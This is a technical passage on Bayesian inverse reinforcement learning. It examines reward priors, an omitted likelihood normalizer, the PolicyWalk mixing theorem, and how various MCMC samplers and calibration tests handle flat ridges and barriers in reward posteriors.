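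Under the uniform prior, the reward with the highest posterior density had an error of 4.45. Choi and Kim found this reward without sampling, which suggests that the likelihood pushed the weights outwards, although a chain that barely moved from a random starting point could also produce a large error. The uniform prior still led to policies with a smaller average loss than the Gaussian prior did, 1.38 against 2.21. With 144 weights, the uniform prior led to the larger loss, 0.80 against 0.54. A large error in the weights need not harm behaviour when much of it lies in their size or in other directions that don't affect the policy.

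Restricting rewards to a box can also lead to a worse policy. Choi and Kim describe a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other action returns to the first state. The expert always tries to move right. The analyst knows the three middle rewards, restricts the first and last to between 0 and 1, and gives those two Gaussian priors with variance 1 centred on their true values. Yet in the first state, the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward chooses to return instead of trying to move right. With a uniform prior, it also makes this mistake in the second state.

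Choi and Kim conclude that analysts should prefer the reward with the highest posterior density, which gives the right policy here. They stress that the prior mean equals the true reward, which holds only before the box truncates the Gaussian distributions. Truncation changes the prior means from 0.1 and 1 to 0.47 and 0.54, and with rewards equal to the new means, staying in the first state is clearly better. The example is weaker evidence against posterior means than it looks, because the box had already moved the prior towards the wrong policy.

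Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimizes the expected policy loss over the posterior. Choi and Kim's example doesn't contradict this, because a policy can be the best on average over the rewards in a box and still be wrong for the true reward.

### Removing the limits

The flat prior without limits seems to avoid all these problems, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying it. In the two-state process, the total posterior mass would be

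∫∫ P(data | d) dd dm = ∫ P(data | d) dd × ∫ dm

The second integral is infinite because m can be any real number and the likelihood doesn't depend on it, so no observed behaviour in this process can make the posterior proper. The same happens in any process that never ends, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. The first integral is also infinite if the demonstrator never errs.

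PolicyWalk would still run and return samples. Each accepted move changes m by δ/2, up or down with equal probability, so after t accepted moves from a fixed start the level has a standard deviation of (δ/2)√t. With δ = 0.1, that is 5 after 10,000 accepted moves and 50 after a million, so the spread an analyst reported would depend on how long the program ran.

Fixing one reward at zero removes the constant shift. In the two-state process, the flat prior then gives a proper posterior as long as the demonstrator entered each state at least once. Fixing one reward isn't enough for the four-state process from the background section, where the reward can still move between s2 and s3.

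The level is less of a problem when behaviour depends on it. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a grid of nine cells in which reaching one corner ends the episode. They found that the corner's reward can be negative only if other rewards are negative too, in which case the expert might be heading there to escape them. They used a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10, which keeps the posterior proper even where the data provide little information.

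### The missing normalizer

In the Boltzmann likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir write the sum over actions, or normalizer, as Z_i, without showing that it depends on the reward. When they multiply the observations together, they obtain their equation 3 for the posterior, here with β in place of their α:

P(R | data) = (1/Z′) exp(β Σ Q*(s_i, a_i)) P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir call Z′ a normalizing constant and point out that their sampler needs only ratios of densities, where constants cancel. The probability of the data in Bayes' rule does cancel, but the sums over actions depend on R, so they don't.

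A sampler that took this formula literally would prefer high rewards for no reason. Adding c to every reward raises each Q-value by c/(1 − γ), so with k observations the density grows by a factor of

exp(βkc/(1 − γ))

With ten observations, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, raising every reward by 0.1 makes the density 22,000 times as large but doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state process chooses evenly, entering each state five times from s1 and five times from s2. The level has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.48 with the normalizer, but a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.03 without it. Omitting the normalizer would make twenty choices that look random appear to prove that both states are almost as rewarding as the box allows. It also shrinks the standard deviation of d, which the data do determine, from 0.44 to 0.07.

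Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain the normalizer's purpose in *Inverse Reward Design*, which studies a related problem where the evidence about an engineer's goals is a reward function the engineer wrote. The normalizer compares the observed choice with the alternatives, so a reward function does not become more probable just by rating every trajectory higher. They prove that, as a result, shifting all the features by the same amount leaves the posterior unchanged.

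Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, illustrate the mistake of omitting the normalizer with a robot that learns how to hold a cup. The person wants the cup either horizontal (angle s = 0) or vertical (s = π/2). The reward is −5(s + 1) if they want it horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical, so the vertical reward is higher at every angle. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontally and β = 1, the probability that they want it horizontal is 95% with the normalizer and 3% without it.

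Hoegerman and Losey also prove that ignoring the normalizer is safe if it has the same value for every reward. For linear rewards with unit-length weights, they show that this requires the feature totals of all possible trajectories to form a sphere centred on zero, which is rare in practice. In their simulations of three robot tasks with 100 demonstrators each, ignoring the normalizer gave the least accurate rewards in every task. These experiments concern whole trajectories, for which the normalizer is an integral that a program can only approximate. For single actions, it is a short sum of Q-values that PolicyWalk has already computed in step 3, so keeping it adds almost no computation.

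Most later papers write out the normalizer's sum over actions in full, including those by Choi and Kim, Brown and Niekum, and Chan and van der Schaar (2021, *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Bajgar and colleagues drop only the transition probabilities, which do not depend on the reward. Hoegerman and Losey list Brown and colleagues' study of risk-aware active learning among those that may omit the normalizer, but its likelihood includes the full sum.

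*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It gives the 2007 likelihood only as proportional to exp(αQ*), which is correct for comparing actions under one reward but not for comparing rewards. Its counterexample, meant to show that updating on Q-values can be irrational, also multiplies the prior by an exponential without normalizing over actions. The counterexample's conclusion depends on miscalculating e^(−1)/(1 + e^(−1)) as 0.39 when it is 0.27. With the correct value, the update behaves as it should.

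Equation 3 may have been shorthand, and Ramachandran and Amir's program may have computed the full likelihood, but the proof of their main theorem uses the shortened formula.

### What Theorem 4 proves

Theorem 4 states that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly, a guarantee that is rare for Markov chains. The theorem assumes a uniform prior on a box with Rmax = O(1/N), so the box shrinks at least in proportion to 1/N as the number of states N grows. The chain then comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

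The proof relies on a lemma by Applegate and Kannan about walks on a grid inside a cube. Let f be the logarithm of the density. The lemma requires two bounds. L limits how steeply f can change, and D limits how far f can sag below a straight line drawn between any two of its values. The number of steps is then

O(N² Rmax² L² e^(2D) log(1/ε))

Ramachandran and Amir take f to be β Σ Q*(s_i, a_i) and compare it with the corresponding sum for one fixed policy, which is linear in the rewards and therefore doesn't sag. Since every Q-value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ), they obtain

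D = 2βN·Rmax/(1 − γ)

If Rmax is proportional to 1/N, the N cancels and D stays constant. With L = O(N), the whole bound reduces to N² log(1/ε).

The proof omits the normalizer and has two other errors. The sum runs over the k observations, so the formula for D should contain k instead of N. The bound on L divides the largest possible change in f by a distance about as large as the box, but L must also hold for rewards that are close together. Both errors can be fixed. Changing every reward by at most x changes each Q-value by at most x/(1 − γ), which limits the slope, and restoring the normalizer changes only the constants. But the corrected theorem requires k to grow no faster than N. As demonstrations are added in the same environment, D grows in proportion to k and the bound grows exponentially.

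With N = 100, Rmax = 1/100, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the paper's formula gives D = 20, so the constant e^(2D) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. A chain may mix much faster than its upper bound suggests, but a bound this large gives no practical guidance on how long to run it. Chan and van der Schaar also object to the N², because it makes the bound vacuous for large problems, and they note that the bound doesn't apply when the number of states is infinite. Bajgar and colleagues found that PolicyWalk's time per effective draw rises steeply with the number of states.

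### Why a small box is a restriction

The size of the reward box determines what the analyst can learn from the data. Ramachandran and Amir say that Rmax = O(1/N) is "not really a restriction", because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing its optimal policy. This is true, but it applies only to the mean after the analyst has computed it.

With the same numbers, every Q-value lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so two of them differ by at most 0.2, and no action can be more than e^0.2 = 1.22 times as likely as another. The exact limit is slightly lower, 1.20, because both Q-values contain the reward of the current state. An expert who always chooses correctly therefore looks almost like one who chooses at random. Most rewards in the box give ratios far below this limit. If two next states differ in value by 0.01, the better choice has a probability of 50.2%, and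 it would take about 200,000 choices to distinguish that from 50% by two standard errors.

The two-state process behaves the same way in a box with Rmax = 0.01. With Rmax = 1, a demonstrator who entered s1 in 100 out of 100 choices made it practically certain that s1 has the higher reward. In the small box, the same choices raise the probability from 50% to only 65%. Multiplying the rewards by 100 afterwards gives d a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.80, hardly different from the prior's 0.82. The policy for the mean reward still correctly enters s1, but almost all the information in the 100 choices is lost, and later rescaling cannot recover it. A risk bound computed from these draws would be distorted because the draws are artificially diffuse.

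If the analyst also multiplied β by 100, the posterior would keep exactly the shape it had in the large box, since behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward. But D also contains this product. With N = 100, D would rise from 20 to 2,000, and e^(2D) would become e^4000. If β grows in proportion to N, the bound on the number of steps is exponential in N, and the theorem no longer shows rapid mixing. It therefore guarantees fast sampling only where the demonstrations have limited influence on the posterior.

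### The test with sixteen states

Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior directly. For a 16-state process, they generated many rewards and kept those that led the expert to produce the observed trajectory. They plotted the rewards of two arbitrary states, on axes from −1 to 1, for both this set and PolicyWalk's draws, and judged the two distributions very close.

The idea is good, because keeping only the rewards that reproduce the data gives samples from a posterior without a Markov chain. The comparison should reveal a severe sampling error in these two rewards. It should also reveal whether the program left out the normalizer, since its draws would then crowd towards high rewards. The match is therefore mild evidence that equation 3 omitted the normalizer only as shorthand.

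But the comparison shows only one of the 120 pairs that 16 states form, and the match is judged by eye. If the trajectory provides little information about those two states, both plots will mostly reproduce the distribution from which the rewards were drawn, and they can match even if the chain covers other directions badly. The test also can't show whether the box is a sensible prior. The generated rewards and the posterior draws are confined to the same box, so their reward levels will match whether or not its limits are meaningful.

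In the same paper's larger experiments, on random processes with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir report that their method estimated the true reward more accurately than an earlier algorithm and that its policies had lower loss. Both measures evaluate a single estimated reward, so they don't measure the spread.

### When a box is a good choice

A box gives a proper posterior with any demonstrations, including flawless ones. It takes one number to specify, and readers can easily see which rewards that number rules out. Unlike a unit norm, a box doesn't let evidence about one state's reward change the range allowed for another's.

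Sometimes the limits also reflect real knowledge. Suppose a delivery driver earns between 0 and 30 euros per trip, and the analyst wants to infer from the driver's choices how much each type of trip pays. If the driver strongly prefers one type to another and β is known in the same units, the analyst might infer a difference of 28 euros. The better type must then pay between 28 and 30 euros, and the worse one between 0 and 2. This precision about the level is legitimate because it follows from a pay scale the analyst can document.

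If Rmax = 1 is chosen only because it is a round number, the same calculation gives an equally narrow posterior, but its precision is unjustified. The box can still be adequate if the analyst only wants to compare policies in a process that never ends, because false precision about the reward level doesn't affect that comparison. It must still be wide enough that the largest differences it allows, multiplied by β, can explain how consistently the demonstrator chooses.

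## Samplers on flat ridges

Even with a well-chosen prior, the estimated uncertainty is right only if the sampler's draws represent the posterior. In a wide reward box, for instance, the posterior can have a long ridge along which all the rewards shift by the same amount, and the sampler has to cover its whole length. Random-walk samplers, such as PolicyWalk and the one in Bayesian REX, do this slowly.

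### Why a random walk is slow

The posterior density falls steeply to the sides of a ridge, so a sampler that takes large steps in random directions usually proposes points of negligible density and rejects them. To accept a fair share of proposals, it must take steps not much longer than the ridge is wide. The density is nearly flat along the ridge, so the chain moves forward about as often as backward, and the steps partly cancel. After t accepted steps of size s, it has typically moved a distance of s√t, so covering a length L takes about (L/s)² accepted steps.

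The two-state process shows how large this number can be. The following figures are derived. Suppose β = 10, Rmax = 1, and the demonstrator entered s1 in 731 of 1,000 choices. The estimated difference d between the rewards is then 0.111, with a standard deviation of 0.008, while the level m can lie anywhere in a range of length 1.89.

If PolicyWalk's grid spacing δ is 0.1, every move changes d by 0.1, or about 13 standard deviations. Once d reaches its best grid value, the chain accepts even the kind of move that lowers the posterior less with a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, so in practice it never leaves the level where it first fits the data. With δ = 0.01, the chain accepts about half of its proposals, and each accepted move changes the level by 0.005. The ridge is 378 such moves long, so covering it takes about 378², or 143,000, accepted moves.

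With four times as many choices, the ridge would be half as wide, so the analyst would have to halve δ and the sampler would need four times as many moves. More data therefore make the level harder to sample, even though no observation depends on the level.

Beskos, Roberts and colleagues (2015) prove a version of this rule in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithm on Ridged Densities*. For a straight ridge of width ε, a Metropolis sampler with steps of order ε needs about 1/ε² moves to travel along it. They also find an exception to the usual advice to tune the step size until the chain accepts a fixed share of proposals, often 23%. A step as long as the ridge has a probability of order ε^n of landing on the ridge, where n is the number of steep directions. If n is 1, such a step succeeds about once in 1/ε attempts, which is faster than taking 1/ε² small steps. If n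 is 3 or more, small steps are faster.

The two-state process has one steep direction. A sampler that changed both rewards at once, using normally distributed steps with standard deviation 1, would accept only about one proposal in 200, but each accepted move would cross a large part of the ridge. PolicyWalk can't make such moves because it changes one reward at a time by a fixed amount. Large steps wouldn't help Bayesian REX because its 12 demonstrations can create up to 11 steep directions.

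### Too little spread, or too much

A chain that has covered only part of a ridge underestimates the spread. If it takes t steps of size s without reaching either end, its draws typically have a standard deviation of s√(t/6) around their own average. In the example with δ = 0.01, 10,000 accepted moves give a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the level, compared with the correct value of 0.55.

Burn-in that the analyst failed to discard can make the reported spread too large. Suppose a weight's posterior standard deviation is 0.01, but 2% of the retained draws come from before the chain reached the bulk of the posterior and lie 0.5 away from it. The reported standard deviation is then 0.07, seven times too large. The 5% quantile hardly changes, because the stray draws make up less than 5% of the total. If they made up 6% and lay on the low side, the reported 5% quantile would fall among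 them.

Pooling chains that haven't converged can also exaggerate the spread. If the posterior of the level has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the analyst starts many short chains at levels spread uniformly from −1 to 1, the pooled draws have a standard deviation close to 0.58. When the starting points have the same distribution as the posterior along the ridge, this procedure gives the right spread even if the chains hardly move. Agreement with the prior along a ridge is therefore weak evidence that a sampler works.

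A third cause is an improper target, such as the unbounded flat prior, under which the level wanders further the longer the program runs. The pseudocode for the 2019 workshop version of Bayesian REX would have this problem if followed literally, because it omits the weight-rescaling step that Brown and Niekum describe in the text. With a uniform prior and no rescaling, each unidentified weight would drift by about 0.005 × √100,000 = 1.6 over the run, whatever the demonstrations were.

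### How far Bayesian REX's chain travels

Brown and colleagues give enough detail about their sampler to estimate how well it mixes. At each step, the program adds normal noise with standard deviation σ = 0.005 to each of the 64 weights, then rescales the weight vector to an L2 norm of 1. The chain runs for 200,000 steps from a random start. Brown and colleagues discard the first 5,000 and keep every 20th of the rest, which leaves 9,750 draws.

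The estimate that follows is a derivation, not a published result. It assumes a flat likelihood, no other restriction on the weights, and no rejections, so the chain simply wanders over the sphere. Only noise at right angles to the current vector w turns it. That noise has 63 dimensions and a typical length of σ√63 = 0.040, so each step turns w by about 0.04 radians. Since the noise favours no direction, the average of the next vector is ρw, where ρ is the average cosine of the turning angle:

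ρ ≈ 1 − 63σ²/2 = 0.99921

The correlation between a weight's values t steps apart is ρ^t, which shrinks by a factor of e every 1,270 steps. Adding up the correlations gives the autocorrelation time:

τ = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) ≈ 2,540

The 195,000 steps after burn-in are therefore equivalent to about 77 independent draws. The burn-in is long enough, because after 5,000 steps the correlation with the starting point is only 0.02. Thinning helps very little, because neighbouring draws in the thinned chain still have a correlation of 0.98.

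Of 77 independent draws, about four would fall below the 5% quantile, which Brown and colleagues report as the VaR. That count slightly understates the precision, because autocorrelation decays faster for an indicator of being in the tail than for the weight itself. The tail ESS for this walk is about 170, or eight or nine draws below the quantile. Even so, the value reported as the 5% quantile could easily be the 2% or the 8% quantile.

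For the No-Op policy in Beam Rider, the mean predicted return was 102.5 and the VaR was −1,557. If the distribution is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 1,010, and with 77 effective draws the mean has a standard error of 115. Policy D, the best of the trained agents, had a mean of 57.6 with a standard error of about 2. The No-Op policy's first place by mean could therefore be due to chance in one run. Sampling error would not change its last place by VaR, since the VaR only ranges from about −1,300 at the 8% quantile to −2,000 at the 2% quantile. Brown and colleagues published their code, so anyone could check this by repeating the run with a different random seed.

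Real rankings would change these numbers. If the chain rejected half of its proposals, it would take twice as long to explore the unidentified directions, and the ESS would fall to about 38. Weights that the rankings determine well have a narrower range, so the chain covers it sooner.

For Seaquest, Brown and colleagues used σ = 0.05, for which the same derivation gives an autocorrelation time of 27 and an ESS of about 7,000. Yet Seaquest was the game in which the posterior wrongly put high probability on doing nothing earning a high return. Slow mixing doesn't explain that error unless the chain rejected most of these larger steps. The other games could reach the total ESS of 400 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend with the original σ too, in about a million steps, which would take less than an hour at the speed Brown and colleagues report.

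The small ESS matters most when a decision depends on a tail probability. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) aim for a policy whose return is within a chosen margin of the optimum with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and 77 independent draws, the standard error of the estimated probability near that threshold would be 3.4 percentage points, so a policy with a 14% chance of missing the margin could pass.

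### The 2019 sampler and its proposal rule

To judge how well the workshop version's sampler mixed, Brown and Niekum plotted three randomly chosen weights over 100,000 steps in Breakout. They wrote that the plots "appear to be rapidly mixing". They may well be right, but the plots give little evidence of how well the later sampler mixes.

The workshop version also used σ = 0.005, but its 65 weights had an L1 norm of 1, so their typical L2 length was about 0.17. The same noise is about six times as large relative to the vector, and the chain loses its correlation about 36 times as fast. With a flat likelihood, its 100,000 steps would be equivalent to around 1,400 independent draws. Brown and colleagues made the chain much slower when they switched to an L2 norm of 1 and kept σ the same.

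The L1 version had a different fault, which was that its proposal was not symmetric. The Metropolis rule requires the chance of proposing w′ from w to equal the chance of proposing w from w′. L2 rescaling meets this requirement because the chance depends only on the angle between the two vectors. *Rapid Mixing of Stereographic MCMC for Heavy-Tailed Sampling* (2026) relies on the same symmetry for a closely related proposal, in which the noise lies in the plane tangent to the sphere at w. *Geodesic slice sampling on the sphere* (2023) draws a random length for the vector before adding noise and rescaling, and also accepts by the plain density ratio. *Dimension-independent Markov chain Monte Carlo on the sphere* (2021) extends this approach to priors that give some directions more weight, by mixing the current vector with a fresh draw from a normal distribution that weights directions in the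 same way.

With L1 rescaling, the chance of proposing a given move depends on the current vector's L2 length as well as the angle. A vector with 65 equal weights has an L2 length of 0.12, while one with a single nonzero weight has a length of 1, so the same noise turns the first much further. The published algorithm does not correct for this difference, so the chain does not sample the uniform prior that Brown and Niekum specified.

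For small steps, we can work out which prior the uncorrected chain actually samples. Let ℓ be the L2 length of a vector whose L1 norm is 1. A uniform distribution on the L1 surface gives each direction a density proportional to ℓ^65, because the same cone of directions cuts out a larger piece of the surface where the surface is further from the origin. The chain moves through directions at a speed proportional to 1/ℓ², so it gives them a density proportional to ℓ². The ratio of the specified density to the chain's is therefore proportional to ℓ^63. Relative to the specified prior, the chain makes vectors of length 0.155 over a thousand times as probable as vectors of length 0.174.

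As a result, the chain draws too few rewards in which some weights are much larger than the rest. With a flat likelihood, a given weight would exceed 0.05 in absolute value in about 1% of the chain's draws, compared with 3.8% under the specified prior. The prior that the 2019 sampler used in effect was therefore closer to the later version's, which treats all directions as equally probable, than to the one specified. Multiplying the acceptance ratio by the ratio of the reverse proposal's probability to the forward proposal's would fix this.

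### A barrier between two answers

A chain that moves slowly along a ridge visibly drifts, but one that can't cross from one part of the posterior to another looks stable. This happens in the earlier unit-circle example, where 620 of 1,000 answers favour the first feature and w2 is equally likely to be near +0.87 or −0.87.

To get from one value to the other by small steps, the chain has to pass through w2 = 0. There w1 is 1, and the model predicts 73.1% agreement instead of the observed 62%. The log-likelihood at that point is lower by

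620 ln(0.620/0.731) + 380 ln(0.380/0.269) ≈ 29

The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. Going round the other side of the circle is even harder, since w1 = −1 predicts only 27% agreement. The barrier grows in proportion to the number of answers if the share in favour stays at 62%:

| Answers | Barrier in nats | Density at the peak divided by density at the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 19 |
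| 400 | 11.7 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 29.2 | 5 × 10¹² |

With 100 answers, a chain crosses easily. With 1,000, a chain with a small step size would need trillions of steps to cross. In practice it stays on the side where it started, and its samples give w2 as either 0.87 ± 0.04 or −0.87 ± 0.04. The correct posterior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The sampler therefore adds false certainty about the weight's sign to the false certainty about its size that the unit norm produced.

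A single chain's draws would not reveal the problem. Four chains started at random points all end up on the same side one time in eight, and then R-hat doesn't reveal it either. If three chains end up on one side and one on the other, R-hat is very large, but pooling the draws would give the two signs probabilities of 75% and 25% instead of 50% each.

Occasional large steps solve the problem here. A proposal that rotates the vector by a normally distributed angle with standard deviation 1 radian would move the chain to the other side about once in 100 steps. The barrier also disappears if there are two or more unidentified dimensions, because the chain can then rotate v from one sign to the other without changing v's length. Bayesian REX has at least 52 unidentified dimensions, so its difficulty is how far the chain must travel.

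### Hamiltonian and Riemannian samplers

A Hamiltonian sampler treats the current reward as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log-posterior. It gives the particle a random push, uses the slope to simulate its motion in many short steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a popular version that sets the path length automatically by stopping each path when the particle starts to turn back.

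Along a straight, flat ridge, the particle keeps its momentum instead of repeatedly reversing, so it covers a length L in about L/s short steps rather than (L/s)². The ridge in the two-state process would take hundreds of steps instead of 143,000. *Geodesic slice sampling on the sphere* tests a Hamiltonian sampler because, it says, the random walk "suffers from diffusive behavior". The steps still can't be much longer than the ridge is wide, and each requires a gradient.

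Momentum helps less on a curved ridge. *Discussion of "Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods"* (Bornn, Cornebise and Peters, 2018) studies observations that are normal with mean θ1 + θ2². All pairs with the same θ1 + θ2² fit equally well, so the ridge is a parabola. With 20 short steps per path, the ordinary Hamiltonian sampler bounced back and forth across the ridge. A Riemannian version, which uses the local curvature of the posterior to stretch and turn its steps, followed the ridge to its far ends. Both accepted about 65% of their proposals. The comparison consists of a few paths chosen as typical, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how much the Riemannian version improves sampling.

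The Riemannian sampler solves an equation by repeated substitution at each short step, and the substitution can fail to converge. Bornn and colleagues found that it fails over a larger region when the steps are longer or the prior is more diffuse. The method therefore becomes less reliable as the ridge gets longer, even though analysts need it most on long ridges.

Reward posteriors can have curved ridges too. When β is free, the pairs of β and reward length with the same product form a hyperbola. Sampling the logarithms of both turns that ridge into a straight line.

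Momentum does not get a sampler across a high barrier. On the circle with 1,000 answers, the particle would need about 29 nats of energy, and a random push has about a 2 × 10⁻¹³ chance of giving it that much.

### ValueWalk

For demonstrations, a sampler also has to compute Q-values for every proposed reward. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this with ValueWalk, which proposes Q-values and works out the reward from them. Going from rewards to Q-values means solving a planning problem, but the reverse takes one application of the Bellman equation:

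R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

The program evaluates the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards. Since the prior is a density over rewards, the program must multiply it by a determinant that accounts for the change of variables. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the resulting chain targets the reward posterior, and report that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference in practice. If rewards depend only on the state, the program can sample one value per state instead of one per state-action pair. The calculation is simple enough to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use NUTS.

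They compared it with PolicyWalk on grid worlds of three sizes and added a version of PolicyWalk that samples rewards with NUTS. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective draw.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with NUTS | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, reaching an ESS of 400 would take PolicyWalk about 27 hours and ValueWalk about five minutes. Switching to NUTS accounts for a factor of 13, and sampling values instead of rewards accounts for a further factor of 24. These times depend on both how long each step takes and how many steps each independent draw needs, so they don't measure mixing alone. But both determine how much of a ridge the chain covers in a fixed computing time.

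PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced similar draws on the smallest grid. Bajgar and colleagues ran PolicyWalk for a million steps and compared its draws with ValueWalk's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. None of the nine rewards showed a significant difference (all p-values were above 0.2). The two samplers move in such different ways that they are unlikely to make the same error, so their agreement is good evidence that a long PolicyWalk run can be correct on a small problem. This evidence does not extend to the larger grids. The test also examined each reward separately, although some of the rewards were tightly correlated.

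Avoiding Markov chains can produce a different kind of artificial certainty. Bajgar and colleagues also tested AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior. It took only 43 seconds, but for some states its posteriors were much narrower than the sampled ones, covering about a quarter of the range in the plots. The true rewards of the goal and of an obstacle were extremely improbable under them. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the narrowness to AVRIL's use of a single estimate of the Q-values, which ties the rewards to that estimate. AVRIL made a separate error, failing to recognize the obstacle as bad, because it had no model of the environment in this test.

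### Moves between equivalent rewards

If the analyst knows which rewards are equivalent, the sampler can jump between them directly. *Identification-aware Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kitagawa and Kuang, 2026) develops this idea for economic models. At each step, its sampler makes an ordinary local move with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, it draws a new point from the posterior restricted to parameters that predict the same data as the current ones, and so have the same likelihood. In terms of the parts u and v, this second move keeps u and redraws v from p(v | u). Mixing the two moves preserves the target distribution.

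They measure mixing by the spectral gap, which is 1 minus the largest correlation that any function of the parameters can have between successive draws. The worst-case autocorrelation time is 2 divided by the gap, minus 1. For the walk on the sphere, the gap is 0.00079, which gives the same 2,540 steps as before.

Kitagawa and Kuang prove that, under conditions on the shape of the flat sets, a random walk's gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/D as the sets' length D grows. The (L/s)² rule implies a gap of order 1/D² for a straight ridge, so the slowdown can be worse than their bound guarantees. For separate peaks, their upper bound on the gap shrinks exponentially with the distance between the peaks. The added jumps keep the gap above a fixed positive value in both cases, provided the jumps reach the other peaks, or a common region of each flat set, with at least some fixed probability.

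One of Kitagawa and Kuang's simulations closely resembles the problem with rewards. They generated 1,000 observations whose mean is μ1 + μ2 and restricted each parameter to between −10 and 10. The data determine the sum to within 0.03, while the ridge is about 25 units long. By the (L/s)² rule, a random walk would need more than a million moves to cover it. They drew 10,000 points with each of three standard methods. The method that starts from draws spread over the whole prior covered the ridge better than the random walk or the Hamiltonian sampler.

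With ten parameters, even 100 million points from that method stayed near where they started. This was a hard test, because Kitagawa and Kuang had started the points in a small region this time. Redrawing the parameters for a given sum covered the whole range in about an eighth of the computing time.

They also tested a model of how economic shocks spread, in a small version and one with 153 parameters. For each, they measured how far the sampled distribution of each coefficient was from a reference obtained by redrawing equivalent values. Lower discrepancies are better. These are the results under a weak prior:

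| Model and sampler | Average discrepancy | Median ESS of 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, NUTS | 0.530 | 2,106 |
| Small model, NUTS with jumps | 0.070 | 599 |
| Large model, NUTS | 0.125 | 3,309 |
| Large model, NUTS with jumps | 0.033 | 2,780 |

In both models, plain NUTS had the higher ESS and the worse coverage. The ESS is calculated from the places the chain visited, so it can be very high even when the chain is confined to part of a ridge. On the circle, for example, a chain stuck near w2 = +0.87 would have an excellent ESS. In the large model, the 90% intervals from plain NUTS contained barely half of the other sampler's draws for some coefficients. The jumps took up only 2.1% of the sampling time. The reference starts from the values each chain visited, so it can't detect regions of u that the chain missed.

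Under a strong prior, the jumps made almost no difference in the large model, with discrepancies of 0.027 and 0.026. A strong prior shortens the ridges, so a local sampler can cover them.

Kitagawa and Kuang don't apply their method to rewards, but it is simple to adapt. In the two-state process, the jump keeps d and draws a new level uniformly from the range the box allows. On the circle, it reverses the sign of w2 half the time. For Bayesian REX, the program would split w into the part that affects the 11 feature differences and the remaining 53 dimensions, then draw a new direction for the second part while keeping its length. It would reject the result if the lowest-ranked demonstration had a negative return. One accepted jump changes all the unidentified weights at once, and the program doesn't need to evaluate the rankings again.

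Poor sampling can also spoil a comparison between priors. Kitagawa and Kuang point out that weakening a prior often adds probability in regions that local samplers explore badly. If the chain misses those regions, the results under the two priors look alike, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the prior hardly matters.

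## Tests and repairs

Poor sampling can hide the effect of a prior, so an analyst should test the sampler before comparing priors. The table lists four tests in that order.

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the sampler without data | Faulty proposals, steps too small to cover the prior | Narrow ridges and barriers that only appear with data |
| Simulate demonstrations from the prior and check calibration | Errors in the likelihood or the sampling | Assumptions that real demonstrators violate |
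| Start chains far apart and compare them along unidentified directions | Chains that have covered only part of a ridge | Regions that no chain has reached |
| Rerun the same data under other conventions | Results that depend on the convention | Assumptions that every version shares, such as a wrong β |

### Testing the sampler

Without data, the posterior equals the prior, whose spread the analyst can calculate. On the unit sphere with 64 features, for example, each weight should have a standard deviation of 0.125. The chain should start at one extreme point, such as a vector with a single nonzero weight, because many chains started at random draws from the prior would reproduce its spread even if they never moved.

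This test would have exposed the asymmetric proposal in the 2019 version of Bayesian REX. A given weight would have exceeded 0.05 in absolute value in about 1% of draws instead of 3.8%. With about 1,400 effective draws, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. But the test would not reveal the barrier in the unit-circle example, because without data the chain moves freely around the circle.

In simulation-based calibration checking, the analyst draws a true reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations from it, runs the sampler on them, and records the rank of the true value among the sampler's draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common.

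The faults this check can detect depend on which quantities the analyst ranks. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that a program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes on every quantity that depends only on the parameters. Ranking the likelihood of the data as well exposed the fault after a handful of simulations. They also tested a program that got the distribution of each of two parameters right but ignored their correlation. It passed on each parameter but failed on their sum, their difference and the likelihood.

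The second fault would matter in the two-state process. Suppose the data have determined the difference between the two rewards, and each reward has a normal prior with standard deviation 0.58. Each reward then has a posterior standard deviation of 0.41, almost all of it from uncertainty about the level they share. A program that treated the rewards as independent would report the right standard deviation for each one, but it would understate the standard deviation of the level (0.29 instead of 0.41) and overstate that of the difference (0.58 instead of nearly 0).

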